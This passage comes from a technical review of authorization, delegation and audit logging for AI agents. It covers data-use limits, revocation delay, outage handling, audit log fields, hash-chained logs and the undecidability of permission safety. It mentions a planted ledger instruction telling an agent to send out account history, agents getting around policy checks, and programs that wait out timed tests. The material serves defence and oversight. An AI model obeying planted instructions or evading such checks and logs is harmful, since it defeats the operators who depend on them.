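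Surapani and colleagues conclude that no mechanism in their corpus limits accumulated use of information by reference to the original task. They reached this conclusion by rating ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements:

| Requirement | Best rating for any family | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each call to a verified chain of principals | Substantial | Chains that cross organisations |
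| Make delegation explicit | Substantial | A way to state a task's limits that the target service can check |
| Narrow authority at each step | Complete | Evidence of narrowing between systems with no shared vocabulary |
| Limit accumulated data use | Partial | Any limit based on the task |
| End authority at the right time | Substantial | Checks and revocations that follow the task's progress |
| Check every call outside the model | Complete | A standard that makes every call pass through a check |
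| Keep tamper-resistant records | Substantial | Matching records from different organisations |

A "complete" rating applies only within a mechanism's declared scope. For example, a sandbox can fully control which files a program opens on one machine but can't determine whether an email suits the user's task. The two mechanisms rated partial for accumulated use are information-flow control, which restricts where data from a given source can go, and tokens that record an action's origins. Both can help show which sources contributed to an answer, but not what the answer reveals.

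The strength of this finding depends on how the researchers chose their sources. They searched ACM and IEEE publications, Scopus-indexed literature, Google Scholar and arXiv, mainly for work from 2023 to 2026. From about 180 candidates, they kept 89 that dealt with authorization, were in English and weren't vendor marketing. Two of the researchers rated the mechanisms independently and settled nine disagreements among 70 ratings by discussion. They call the result a structured narrative review and don't claim systematic coverage. So an undocumented system at a large company could do what no mechanism in the corpus does, though a widely used one would probably have been mentioned somewhere in the literature.

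Bounded Agents comes close in one respect, because a company could set a lower damage limit for a smaller task. But it assigns weights to individual resources, so it can't account for two files that are harmless separately but sensitive together. For now, an operator can limit how many records an agent reads for a task, keep certain sources out of the same session, or have a person review conclusions the agent draws from several sources. A limit on records is easy to enforce but crude, since two answers, both totals, were enough to reveal Tom's salary.

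### Fresh information and its cost

A live view can use snapshots or a stream of events. A snapshot is a full copy of the current permissions, taken at intervals. Each new snapshot corrects errors in the last one, but a grant that begins and ends between two snapshots never appears. An event stream can include that grant, but one lost event may leave the view wrong indefinitely. A sensible compromise is to number the events, apply them to the latest snapshot, and take a new snapshot whenever a number is missing.

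Many enforcement points also keep a cache, a temporary store of recent answers, so that they don't have to look up the same grant for every call. After a revocation, the old answer may remain in use until it expires. Liu and colleagues suggest setting a budget for this period:

calls on stale authority = *v* × (cache lifetime + delivery delay)

Here *v* is the agent's rate of calls. If the cache lifetime is 60 seconds and the delivery delay is 5 seconds, an agent that makes five calls a second could make 325 calls after someone revokes its access. Reducing the cache lifetime to 5 seconds would cut this to 50 calls but require up to twelve times as many lookups.

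A cached decision can also become wrong even when no permission has changed. For example, "The assistant may publish" stops being correct once the assistant reads payroll. A cache should therefore store facts such as Lena's grants, and the enforcement point should check the session history again for each call.

Surapani and colleagues estimate that deciding whether to allow a call based on the task, the delegation chain and the origin of the arguments may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, 200 calls would add 20 seconds to a task. They suggest a quick check for familiar, low-risk calls and a full check for the rest. An attacker could exploit this by provoking many borderline calls to overload the full check.

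Silverlock's model for Cloudflare deals with stale information by holding data back until every component has the new state. In one example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night and posts a summary for the finance team. When the report arrives, the software around the agent's AI model withholds it and starts a change to a restricted state, in which the agent can only read two named ledgers and post a summary in a fixed format. The AI model receives the report only after each enforcement point has stopped using the old state, cleared its cached decisions and confirmed the change.

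One ledger contains a planted instruction to send the full account history to the processor's support desk. The agent could have contacted the support desk at the start of the task, but the restricted state has removed that access. The tool check and the network both block the agent's attempt to send the history. Even with a person's approval, the agent can't regain access during this task and has to start a newly authorised task.

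This approach closes the gap between reading sensitive data and restricting the agent, but the slowest component determines the delay. Silverlock does not report how long that delay is or how often the restrictions would block useful work. Cloudflare sells the kind of network and security services the model relies on, so it has a commercial interest in companies adopting the model. The design also fixes the agent's maximum access when the task begins. If Mara lost a permission halfway through, that maximum would presumably stay the same until the task ended, although a system that checks her account directly would still refuse the agent.

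### When the authority service is down

If an enforcement point can't reach the service that holds the current grants and history, it must either refuse calls or allow them without a proper check. Silverlock's model refuses them, and a single missing confirmation is enough to block the data. Muruaga's system also refuses any action it can't record. Refusing is safer for the data, but one failure can then stop every agent in the company, and anyone who can overload the service can cause one.

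During a short outage, a company might prefer to let agents continue harmless reads using recently cached grants, but block them from publishing, paying or deleting. This is reasonable for public information. For anything confidential, it's a problem because the service will have no record of what the agent read during the outage, which the session history is meant to include. The enforcement point would have to keep its own list of those reads and add them to the history before allowing the agent to send anything out.

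Refusing a call halfway through a task can also do damage, as can repeating a call whose reply was lost. If the service fails after the assistant asks it to publish a page but before the reply arrives, the assistant doesn't know whether the page exists, and a second attempt may publish it twice. Repeating a payment could cost money. The enforcement point should therefore mark such a call "outcome unknown" and check with the target service before allowing another attempt.

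## What logs must record to show authority

Enforcement points and target systems both keep logs, but these may describe an action without showing what authorised it. Suppose Tom asks the invoice assistant about a supplier, and the assistant opens a payroll file through Mara's account. The file store's log might contain this line:

```
2026-09-14 10:15:07   mara   read   /payroll/september.xlsx   success
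```

The log line is accurate, but anyone reading it would conclude that Mara opened the file. To show the authority behind the action, the log would also have to record that Tom made the request, the assistant chose the file, and the file store allowed the read because of Mara's permissions.

According to Microsoft's July 2026 guidance, the logs may show after an incident which tool the agent called, but not who authorised the action, under which role, or whether it was within the intended scope. The investigation then stalls even though no log is missing.

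### The fields an auditor needs

The same guidance lists the fields that agent logs should contain. Here is how they compare with the full set an auditor needs:

| Field | What it establishes | In Microsoft's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Who asked for the action | Yes, as the "on behalf of" user |
| Agent instance | Which copy of the agent acted, with which configuration | Partly, as the agent's identity |
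| Execution identity | Whose permissions the target system checked | Partly, as the role used |
| Delegation chain | Which agents passed the request on, in order | No |
| Scope in force | What access the agent had for this call | Yes |
| Tool and arguments | What the agent asked for | Partly, as the action taken |
| Resource | What the action affected | Yes |
| Policy version | Which rules applied at the time | No |
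| Decision | Whether a check allowed the call, and under which rule | Only in a later warning |
| Result | What the call did or returned | No |
| Time | When it happened | Yes |
| Correlation identifier | Which other entries belong to the same request | Yes |

Microsoft's list is probably enough for one agent that calls one tool. It has no field for agents between the user and the tool, although a correlation identifier could connect their separate entries if each agent keeps a log. The table's warning is about logs that contain only the model's replies, which Microsoft considers useless for investigating an incident because they omit the tool calls, scopes and authorization decisions.

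Surapani and colleagues also want the log to include the state of the delegation chain at the time of the call, because the final token may not show it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) record the action the model proposed separately from the one that ran. If a person approved the action, the entry includes the approver's identity and the prompt that person saw. The researchers leave out the model's written reasoning because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because the model's provider may forbid customers to log it.

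### A record for the payroll file

With all the fields, the entry for Tom's request could look like this:

```
{
  "time": "2026-09-14T10:15:07Z",
  "correlation_id": "request-4471",
  "requester": "tom",
  "agent_instance": "invoice-assistant, copy 3, configuration 12",
  "delegation_chain": ["invoice-assistant"],
  "execution_identity": "file-store account of mara",
  "scope_in_force": "read any file open to this account",
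  "tool": "read_file",
  "arguments": { "path": "/payroll/september.xlsx" },
  "resource": "file 90217",
  "policy_version": "gateway rules 31",
  "decision": "allow, rule 7: assistant may use read_file",
  "result": "success, 212 rows"
}
```

These facts are spread across three systems. The agent-building platform has Tom's sign-in, the gateway has the policy version and the decision, and the file store has the file's permanent identifier. The company therefore has to pass the correlation identifier through all three and combine their log entries afterwards.

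Removing even one field can make a question unanswerable:

| Missing field | Question nobody can answer | Why the other fields don't help |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Did someone get payroll data that their own account couldn't open? | The execution identity is Mara's account, which may open payroll |
| Policy version | Did the gateway apply its rules correctly at 10:15? | The current rules may be different |
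| Correlation identifier | Did the salaries on a web page published at 10:17 come from this request? | The assistant may have been working for several people at once |

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, turn this into a general rule. They check a policy against the log and allow three results: the agent complied, the agent violated the policy, or the log can't settle it (written ⊥). If F is the set of fields needed to check a policy, then:

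if some field in F is absent from every relevant entry, the result is ⊥

For example, a company might forbid agents from giving payroll data to anyone whose own account can't open it. Checking this rule requires the requester's name. If the log never includes that name, recording more entries doesn't help.

The log must also include failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent queries customer records and sends an email. A policy check had blocked the agent's first version, and a person had approved the second. If the log omits the blocked attempt and the approval, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around them.

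### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common format for reporting what they do. These reports form traces, each following one request through several programs. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists attributes for AI systems, including identifiers for the agent, its version and the conversation, along with the tool's name, arguments and result. It doesn't list the requester, the execution identity, the delegation chain, the scope, the policy version or the decision. A company that logged only these attributes could reconstruct the assistant's actions in detail, but not why any system allowed them.

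The list may still change. OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and they had no official release as of 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). An earlier version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, requires the agent's identifier only where it applies. It also allows sampling, which means keeping only some traces to save space. Sampling is fine for finding slow requests but not for audit logs, because the system might discard the trace that contains the one payroll read.

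*Observability in Agentic Networking* fills some of the gaps. It is a proposal from the Kubernetes project, which makes software for running programs across many machines. It passes identifiers for the user and the agent from one program to the next, and it records details of the permission check, including the rule that decided it. In its example, an agent tries to delete a customer's data and a gateway refuses. The entry gives the action as "deny" but the outcome as "success" because the check itself worked. It also shows that the gateway refused by default because no rule allowed the call.

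The new attributes don't include the policy's version, the scope or any agents between the user and the last agent. The user's identifier is also sent as ordinary text that a compromised agent could change, so the gateway should record the identity from a verified token instead.

### What AWS's audit log covers

AWS CloudTrail logs requests to a customer's account. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* lists fields for the identity that made the request, the service, the action and the region. When an agent runs under a role, the identity field contains the role and the session, so CloudTrail records the execution identity well.

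A log can sometimes identify the person too. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* shows an "onBehalfOf" field, which contains the user's identifier when a request is made for someone who signed in through AWS's sign-in service for employees. When an outside supplier uses temporary delegated access, AWS adds the supplier's account number to the log.

For other agents, the company can set a source identity, a name that AWS attaches to the session and copies into later log entries. The security company Red Canary demonstrated that the name stays attached when a user switches roles, so an investigator can trace the last action back to that user. If the reporting agent starts a session for Lena, the company could set the source identity to "lena". An agent that works for several people would need a separate session for each.

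AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* warns that AWS doesn't control the value of this name, so it is only as reliable as the system that supplies it. The source identity also leaves out the invoice assistant, which passed Lena's request to the reporting agent. None of these identity fields records which policies, or which versions of them, allowed the request. To check an old decision, an auditor would need copies of the role's policy, the bucket's policy and any session policy in force that day.

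### Recording a chain with PROV

PROV, a standard published in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), offers a common way to record who was responsible for what. It describes entities (such as files), activities (such as publishing a page) and agents. An agent in PROV can be a person, an organisation or a program. One of its relations, "acted on behalf of", connects the agent that acted to the agent responsible for it, and can also name the activity. Lena's request to publish a page of unpaid bills would need these statements, in simplified form:

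```
wasAssociatedWith(publish-page, reporting-agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(reporting-agent, invoice-assistant, publish-page)
actedOnBehalfOf(invoice-assistant, lena, publish-page)
```

A program can start with the published page's activity and follow the statements from the reporting agent to the assistant and then to Lena. If another agent joins the chain, the log needs one more statement.

PROV makes the activity optional, but an audit log should always include it. Without it, the log might record only that the assistant acts on behalf of Lena and also on behalf of Mara. An auditor could then trace the page to either of them.

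The relation records responsibility rather than permission. It has no standard fields for the scope or the policy decision, so a company has to add its own. Recording the relation also doesn't prove that the statement is true. A signature from each party would help, but Surapani and colleagues point out that a signature proves only that someone's key was used to approve the delegation. It can't prove that Lena intended the particular action the agent chose. They also rate links of this kind as the part of an audit log that takes the most resources to store and search at scale.

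### How a hash-chained log works

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone has altered the log. Kodathala (2026), in *AIAUTHZ*, describes a gateway called aiAuthZ that links its log entries with SHA-256. This is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The hash of entry *n* is:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, *n*, contents of entry *n*)

The process has four steps:

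1. The gateway writes the entry's fields in a fixed format, so the same facts always produce the same text.
2. It combines this text with the entry's number and the previous entry's hash, and calculates the new hash.
3. It stores the number, the previous hash and the new hash with the entry.
4. To verify the log, a program starts from a fixed initial value, repeats every calculation and reports the first mismatch.

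Suppose entry 42 records Tom's payroll request, and an administrator wants it to look like Mara's:

| What the administrator does | What verification finds |
|---|---|
| Changes "tom" to "mara" in entry 42 | Entry 42 doesn't match its own hash |
| Also recalculates the hash of entry 42 | Entry 43 contains the wrong previous hash |
| Deletes entry 42 instead | The numbers jump from 41 to 43 |
| Changes entry 42 and recalculates every later hash | Nothing |

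The last method works because the calculation needs no secret key, so anyone who can rewrite the whole table can produce a new chain as consistent as the original. To detect this, the company has to keep a copy of a recent hash somewhere the administrator can't change it. Kodathala suggests storage that locks files against changes, or a public log that only accepts additions. The rewritten chain won't match the saved hash, but the mismatch doesn't show which entry the administrator changed. Entries made after the last saved hash remain unprotected.

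Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each layer of protection adds. They tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions, including the last two:

| Kind of tampering | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
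| Creating a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain did not cover the final event because no later event contained its hash. Grouping events into batches of 100, each with its own combined hash, solved this. A second version of the log is harder to detect because each version is internally consistent. Only a hash saved elsewhere can show which came first.

The researchers save these hashes on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network. They consider write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. A blockchain is more useful in a dispute between two companies that hadn't agreed in advance on someone to hold the evidence.

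A hash chain can't reveal an event that never entered the log, such as a payroll read that bypassed the gateway. It also can't show whether an entry was true when written, so anything an attacker writes after taking over the machine is unreliable. By default, aiAuthZ only allows or denies calls, and another program carries them out, so an "allow" entry doesn't prove that the action took place.

### The evidence in *Auditable Agents*

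Nian and colleagues wrote *Auditable Agents* as a position paper, and it doesn't present a single new system. They argue that an auditor has to be able to recover an agent's actions and their context, check them against policy, identify who was responsible, and trust the evidence. For trust, they rank logs on four levels:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
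| 1 | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but nothing binds their contents together |
| 2 | A hash chain reveals changes |
| 3 | Digital signatures let outsiders verify the log without relying on the system that made it |

The paper's evidence on running systems comes from Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs. Aegis works with 14 agent frameworks and produces level 3 logs. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly blocked six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls, the check added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Few users would notice this, since a model usually takes at least a second to respond.

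Most of that delay probably comes from checking the call and contacting the server. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 0.05 milliseconds to record an event, with a recorder that also chains its entries. Kodathala's published overhead for aiAuthZ, at most 0.03 milliseconds, covers only the policy decision, so it can't be compared with either.

The security result is weak evidence, because the attacks were few and hand-picked, and one of the paper's lead authors also created Aegis. The paper makes a more convincing case that detailed, signed logs don't have to slow agents down much. But Aegis records only the program that made the call and its session, not the full delegation chain, which would connect the payroll read to Tom when several agents are involved.

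The paper also covers what an auditor can do when logs are missing. A method called implicit execution tracing adds a statistical pattern to each agent's text as the agent writes it. In groups of four to six agents, the method matched 82–87% of the text to the right agent. It could help establish which agent wrote a published page, but it can't show what permission that agent had or whether the agent followed a policy.

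Nian and colleagues cite 617 security findings from a scan of six open-source agent projects to show that current systems are poorly prepared. These findings concern problems such as unchecked tool inputs, so they provide little direct evidence about logging.

### Comparing used and granted permissions

A log that identifies the agent behind each action can also help a company reduce the agent's access. The calculation is a simple subtraction:

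candidates for removal = granted permissions \ permissions used during the period

Suppose the company had done this for the invoice assistant at the end of August, before Tom's request:

| Assistant's access | Uses in 90 days | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | 2,310 | Keep |
| Read the invoice folder | 1,874 | Keep |
| Create tickets | 406 | Keep |
| Read the payroll folder | 0 | Remove |
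| Call the reporting agent | 0 | Keep, for the annual supplier report |

The last two rows look the same in the log. Only someone who knows about the annual report can tell them apart, so a program that automatically removed unused permissions would break the report. A 90-day review would miss a once-a-year task about three times out of four and list its permission as unused. Looking at more than a year of logs solves the problem for annual tasks, but not for permissions that an agent needs only in an emergency, such as permission to restore a backup.

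The company also has to make this comparison for individual folders or files. If the log records only that the assistant used its permission to read files, that permission counts as used and payroll never appears as a candidate for removal. The company also has to separate the assistant's actions from Mara's. She opens payroll for her job, so a log that records only the account name would make the assistant's access look necessary.

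The fact that an agent has used a permission doesn't prove that it needs it, either. After 14 September, the log would show that the assistant had used its payroll access, though that access was granted by mistake. A permission would also appear as used if an attacker had used it.

Microsoft recommends removing stale permissions and granting higher access only for as long as a task requires it. Temporary access makes removal less risky, because if the assistant can request the annual permission when it is needed, removing it by mistake delays the report rather than causing it to fail.

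### Dated snapshots of the permission graph

The log for 14 September contains one payroll read. It doesn't show that the assistant had been able to open payroll since 2 March, when Mara connected her account.

A company can fill this gap by saving dated copies of its permission graph. To find out what the assistant could reach on 10 June, an auditor takes the last copy saved before that date, applies any recorded changes up to 10 June, and runs the usual search. The same method shows when the route to payroll first appeared and how long it stayed open. Together, the saved copies and the log show that the assistant could reach payroll for more than six months and opened it once.

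Each link in the graph needs two sets of dates, one for when the access existed and one for when the collector had a record of it. Suppose the collector didn't find Mara's connection until 20 March. An auditor who asks what the assistant could do on 10 March should see the route to payroll, but an auditor who asks what the security team could have known that day should not see it. If the company overwrites the old graph with corrected data, it can answer only the first question.

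A snapshot should also include the rules for combining links. Without them, an auditor can't tell whether a route that appears in June comes from new access or a changed rule. Adding the snapshot's hash to the hash-chained log would make later changes to the snapshot detectable too.

Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. At 100 bytes per connection, a daily snapshot of a graph with 18,000 connections, like those Hu and Khurshid studied, would take 1.8 megabytes, or less than 0.7 gigabytes a year. Access to the snapshots is a greater concern, because they show an attacker every route to sensitive data.

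### Volume, personal data and retention

Action logs grow faster. The full version of the recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. At that rate, a company whose agents make a million calls a day would produce about 187 gigabytes a year. But storing events in separate fields makes the log easier to search. In one artificial incident, a text search for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search by field returned only that one.

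Most of a log's volume and privacy risk comes from what tools receive and return. If the log stores the full result of the payroll read, it becomes a second copy of the salaries, and different people can probably open it. OpenTelemetry warns that tool arguments and results may contain sensitive information. Surapani and colleagues add that a complete log may hold the user's task, personal data and details from tokens, which makes it an attractive target. For most audits, the file's identifier, the number of rows and a hash of the contents would be enough. The log should never contain a working token, because anyone who read the log could use the token.

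If an auditor needs the contents, the company can encrypt each event with a separate key. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. The protection depends on cooperation, since anyone who obtains a batch's key can work out the key for every event in it.

Removing an entry from a hash-chained log breaks the chain, so personal data must be deleted without removing the entry. Kodathala does this by calculating each entry's hash from the decision and a hash of the contents, and storing the encrypted contents separately. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the contents and adds an entry to record the deletion. The chain still passes verification, and the log still shows what the gateway decided.

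The hash of the deleted contents remains, though. If the contents were short and predictable, such as a salary, someone could calculate the hashes of likely values until one matched. The requester's name is also a problem, because it is personal data and one of the fields an auditor most needs. A company could replace "tom" with a code and keep the list of codes separately, under tighter access. If it later deletes Tom's code from the list, the log will still show that someone other than Mara asked for the file, but not who.

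A company can therefore keep some parts of the log longer than others, subject to any legal retention requirements. It might delete tool results after a month but keep the authority fields and snapshots for several years. If it deleted everything after 90 days, it would have no record of the annual supplier report by the next review.

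## What cannot be computed about an agent's authority

Even with complete logs and dated permission graphs, an operator would be unsure about part of an agent's authority. Some questions have no algorithm that answers them in every case. Others have one, but it could take too long to run. Still others would be easy to answer but depend on a fact that no system records, such as what an outside company's tool does with the text it receives. These problems need different remedies, because a faster computer can't supply missing facts and a better inventory doesn't make the first kind of question solvable.

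### Can a principal ever obtain a given right?

The best-known unsolvable question about permissions comes from Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*. Their model uses an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a user or program that can act) and a column for each object (anything a subject can have rights to, including other subjects). Each cell contains the subject's rights to the object. A small part of the matrix for Mara's company might look like this:

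| | Invoice folder | Payroll folder |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | own, read | read |
| Invoice assistant | none | none |

Commands change the matrix. Each one checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed list of operations. There are only six operations: entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. This command lets the owner of a file share it:

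```
command share(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
```

Mara can use this command to give the assistant access to the invoice folder, but not to payroll, which she can read but doesn't own. If the company adds a command that lets anyone who can read a file share it, she can share payroll too, even though no cell of the matrix has changed. Whether the assistant can get access to payroll therefore depends on the commands as well as the current permissions.

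Harrison and colleagues call a matrix safe for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that lacked it. An operator usually asks a more specific question, such as whether the assistant can ever read payroll. Tripunitara and Li proved in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that this question is also undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. They also corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects its main result.

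The analyst also has to decide whom to trust, since an owner who is free to share a file makes almost any matrix unsafe. Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting trusted subjects from the matrix. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, object that others may still use a trusted subject as an intermediary, so the analyst should keep these subjects in the matrix and assume only that they start no changes themselves. For example, Mara may never misuse payroll, but deleting her would also delete the account through which the assistant reaches payroll.

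### Why no algorithm works in every case

The proof makes the matrix simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head over one cell. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

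Harrison and colleagues represent the machine like this:

| Turing machine | Access matrix |
|---|---|
| A cell of the tape | A subject |
| The order of the cells | Each subject owns the next one |
| Symbol X in a cell | That subject has a right called X to itself |
| The head at a cell, in state *q* | That subject has a right called *q* to itself |
| A possible move | A command |

Suppose the machine, in state *q* at a cell containing X, must write Y, move right and enter state *p*. The matching command checks that subject *s* has the rights *q* and X to itself and owns the next subject, *s′*. It then replaces *s*'s rights *q* and X to itself with Y, and gives *s′* the right *p* to itself. If the head moves beyond the last cell it has used, another command creates a new subject for the next cell.

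At most one command applies at any time, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. The right that represents the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that answered the safety question for every matrix and every set of commands could therefore determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do. Writing a separate algorithm for each system doesn't avoid the problem, because a single fixed set of commands can simulate a machine that runs any program.

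### Simpler rules that allow an answer

Nobody would write such commands for a file store, and more realistic rules can make the question easy to answer. The take-grant model has four fixed rules. A subject can take rights from anything it has the "take" right over, grant its own rights to anything it has the "grant" right over, create new subjects and objects, and give up rights. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) develops the model further.

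If the graph contains only subjects, a subject can obtain a right to something if and only if another subject already has that right and a chain of "take" and "grant" links connects the two. If several subjects each hold part of the access, the chain must reach all of them. Checking this takes time proportional to the number of nodes and links, even though subjects can create new nodes without limit. If the graph also contains passive objects, the conditions are more complicated, but checking them still takes linear time.

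The direction of the links doesn't matter in this test, which is surprising. Suppose the invoice assistant has the "grant" right over the reporting agent, which can read the payroll summary. The assistant can't take anything from the reporting agent, but it can still get the summary if both cooperate:

1. The assistant creates a folder and has "take" and "grant" rights over it.
2. It grants the reporting agent the "grant" right over the folder.
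3. The reporting agent grants the folder its right to read the summary. In practice, it might save a credential there.
4. The assistant takes that right from the folder.

A breadth-first search that follows links only in the direction of control would miss this transfer. But the test assumes everyone cooperates, so it may include transfers that would never happen. Snyder also gives a test for theft, in which the owners of a right never grant it, and a way to find the smallest number of subjects that must take part. An auditor could use that number to rank routes, because misleading one agent is probably easier than misleading four.

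The safety question may also be manageable for ordinary file sharing, in which owners decide who gets access. Li and Tripunitara call it a "myth" that the question is undecidable for all such systems. For one early design, the Graham-Denning scheme, they give an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the input's size.

Purdue University's lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that the question remains undecidable if a system forbids only the removal of rights. Forbidding the creation of subjects and objects makes it decidable, because the matrix then has a finite number of possible states.

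### Answers that take too long

A finite number of states can still be too many to check. With four subjects, five objects and three kinds of right, the matrix has 60 possible entries, each present or absent. That makes 2⁶⁰ states, and checking them all at a million a second would take more than 36,000 years. Harrison and colleagues proved that the question is PSPACE-complete when no new subjects or objects can be created, so no known method is fast in every case.

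An operator can reduce the computation by ignoring every deletion. Rights then only accumulate, so the calculation ends after at most 60 additions. Because commands check only that rights are present, this method finds every right the assistant could obtain, but it may also include some that the assistant could not.

Testing what an agent does, instead of what it may do, runs into similar numbers. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent with a limited context, limited values and tools that always finish. A tester who can only observe the agent's choices may have to check at least this many contexts:

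(B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1

Here L is the number of entries the context can hold, and each entry is a whole number from 0 to B. With 20 entries and ten possible values, the tester needs more than 10²⁰ observations, which would take about three million years at a million observations per second. The problem is still PSPACE-complete even with access to the agent's full description. These are worst cases, and many agents would be easier to check.

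### What an operator can still compute

These limits don't prevent the searches described in earlier sections. A permission graph for one moment has a fixed, finite set of nodes and links, so a breadth-first search always finishes, as does forward chaining over a fixed list of facts. Harrison and colleagues likewise note that their own result doesn't rule out an answer for a particular system or a whole class of systems.

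Recent papers about agents often address the harder question of what an agent will do. *SoK* argues that predicting whether an agent will take a sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem (deciding whether a program ever stops). The halting problem rules out exact prediction for every agent and every input, but an operator can often set a limit on the risk without predicting anything. If the assistant has no route to payroll, it can't read payroll, whatever its model writes. *SoK* therefore goes too far in concluding that nobody can quantify the risk in advance.

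The title of Franco and Gershenson's paper is also stronger than its theorems. They prove that any correct method of certifying agents as safe must fail to certify some safe ones, but accept that someone could in principle prove a particular agent safe.

### Missed effects and false alarms

Suppose the company gives the assistant a maintenance script and two temporary roles. Deleting the invoice archive requires both roles at once, but getting one always removes the other. The script deletes old tickets, but only on 31 December. The company tries two methods of finding out what the assistant can do:

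| Effect | Is it possible? | Analysis that ignores deletions | Test runs in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create tickets | Yes | Reported | Observed |
| Delete the invoice archive | No | Reported, a false alarm | Not observed |
| Delete old tickets | Yes | Reported | Not observed, a missed effect |

The analysis overestimates the assistant's authority, and the tests underestimate it. A better tool could handle both cases, but no tool can avoid both kinds of error for every possible script.

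*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a script that searches for an even number greater than two that isn't the sum of two primes, and publishes payroll if it finds one. Mathematicians have long conjectured that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. The script can publish payroll only if the conjecture is false, so a tool that guesses wrong will either raise a false alarm or miss a leak. Even if someone settles this conjecture, a similar script could search for the answer to any other puzzle. A tool that was right about all such scripts would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To avoid wrong answers, a tool must sometimes answer "unknown" or never finish.

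One run that publishes payroll proves that the script can do so, but a script that has never published payroll in any number of runs may still be able to. A time limit helps only if it also applies in normal use because, as Franco and Gershenson point out, a harmful program can wait until a timed test is over. A script that passes a 60-second test may do damage in the 61st second if the company lets it run that long in production.

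Difficult programs like these are probably rare in ordinary work. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and describes the obstacle as adversarial rather than typical. Their rarity is less reassuring for an agent that reads email from outsiders, since an attacker may try to make it write one.

### Effects that no permission list contains

Even an exact calculation depends on its input, and some of an agent's possible effects appear in no record. The operator then has to limit the effect from outside, assume the worst, or mark it unknown:

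| Source of the effect | What confinement can limit | Cautious overestimate | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell or code interpreter | Files, credentials and network connections | Anything these allow | Flaws in the sandbox |
| Browser | Sites and signed-in accounts | Anything those accounts can do there | What some buttons on a site do |
| Another company's tool | The data and access it receives | The tool may disclose or change all of it | What the tool really does |
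| Credential in a document | The services the agent can contact | Full control of any account there | Which credentials exist |
| Message to a person | The recipients and the wording | Everything the recipients can do | What they will do |

No short list can cover what a shell can do, because each command can start another program. Approving individual tools doesn't help if one of them is an interpreter, since the agent can give it a forbidden program as data to run. The operator can limit what these programs reach without analysing them, by running the shell in a sandbox that contains only invoice files and has no network connection. If the sandbox works, no program the agent writes can reach payroll.

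A browser is harder to confine because a site needs many kinds of request to work. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's requests and maps actions such as making a purchase to the requests that carry them out. Someone has to create and maintain that mapping for each site.

A tool can also do things missing from its description, such as forwarding data to another company. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, the recipients, and the changes it may make elsewhere. Trial runs in a sandbox and records of network traffic can reveal effects missing from the contract, but they can't rule out others. If the tool runs on a supplier's computers, the operator usually can't inspect it and should mark its further effects as unknown.

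A credential in a document can give an agent access that no administrator granted. The invoice folder might contain a contract with the password for a supplier's website. An agent that can read email and open links could take over accounts through password reset links, an example from *SoK*. Scanning documents for secrets finds keys in recognisable formats but can miss an ordinary password, which can look like any other word. If the agent can connect to any site, the cautious overestimate of its access covers most of the internet and is little use. Restricting its connections to the file store and the ticket system makes the estimate manageable, although the agent could still pass the password to someone else.

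Messages to people are the hardest case. The assistant could create a ticket asking a colleague to change a supplier's bank details, and the colleague might do it. Franco and Gershenson compare this to passing a program to an interpreter and conclude that checking it is impossible. The comparison is loose because people don't carry out everything they read, but no list shows what a persuasive message could lead to. Counting everything the recipient can do would make the assistant appear to have the authority of the whole finance department. It is more useful to record a separate "may influence" link and to protect the action itself, for instance by requiring a phone call to the supplier before any change of bank details.

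### Confining agents to well-described tools

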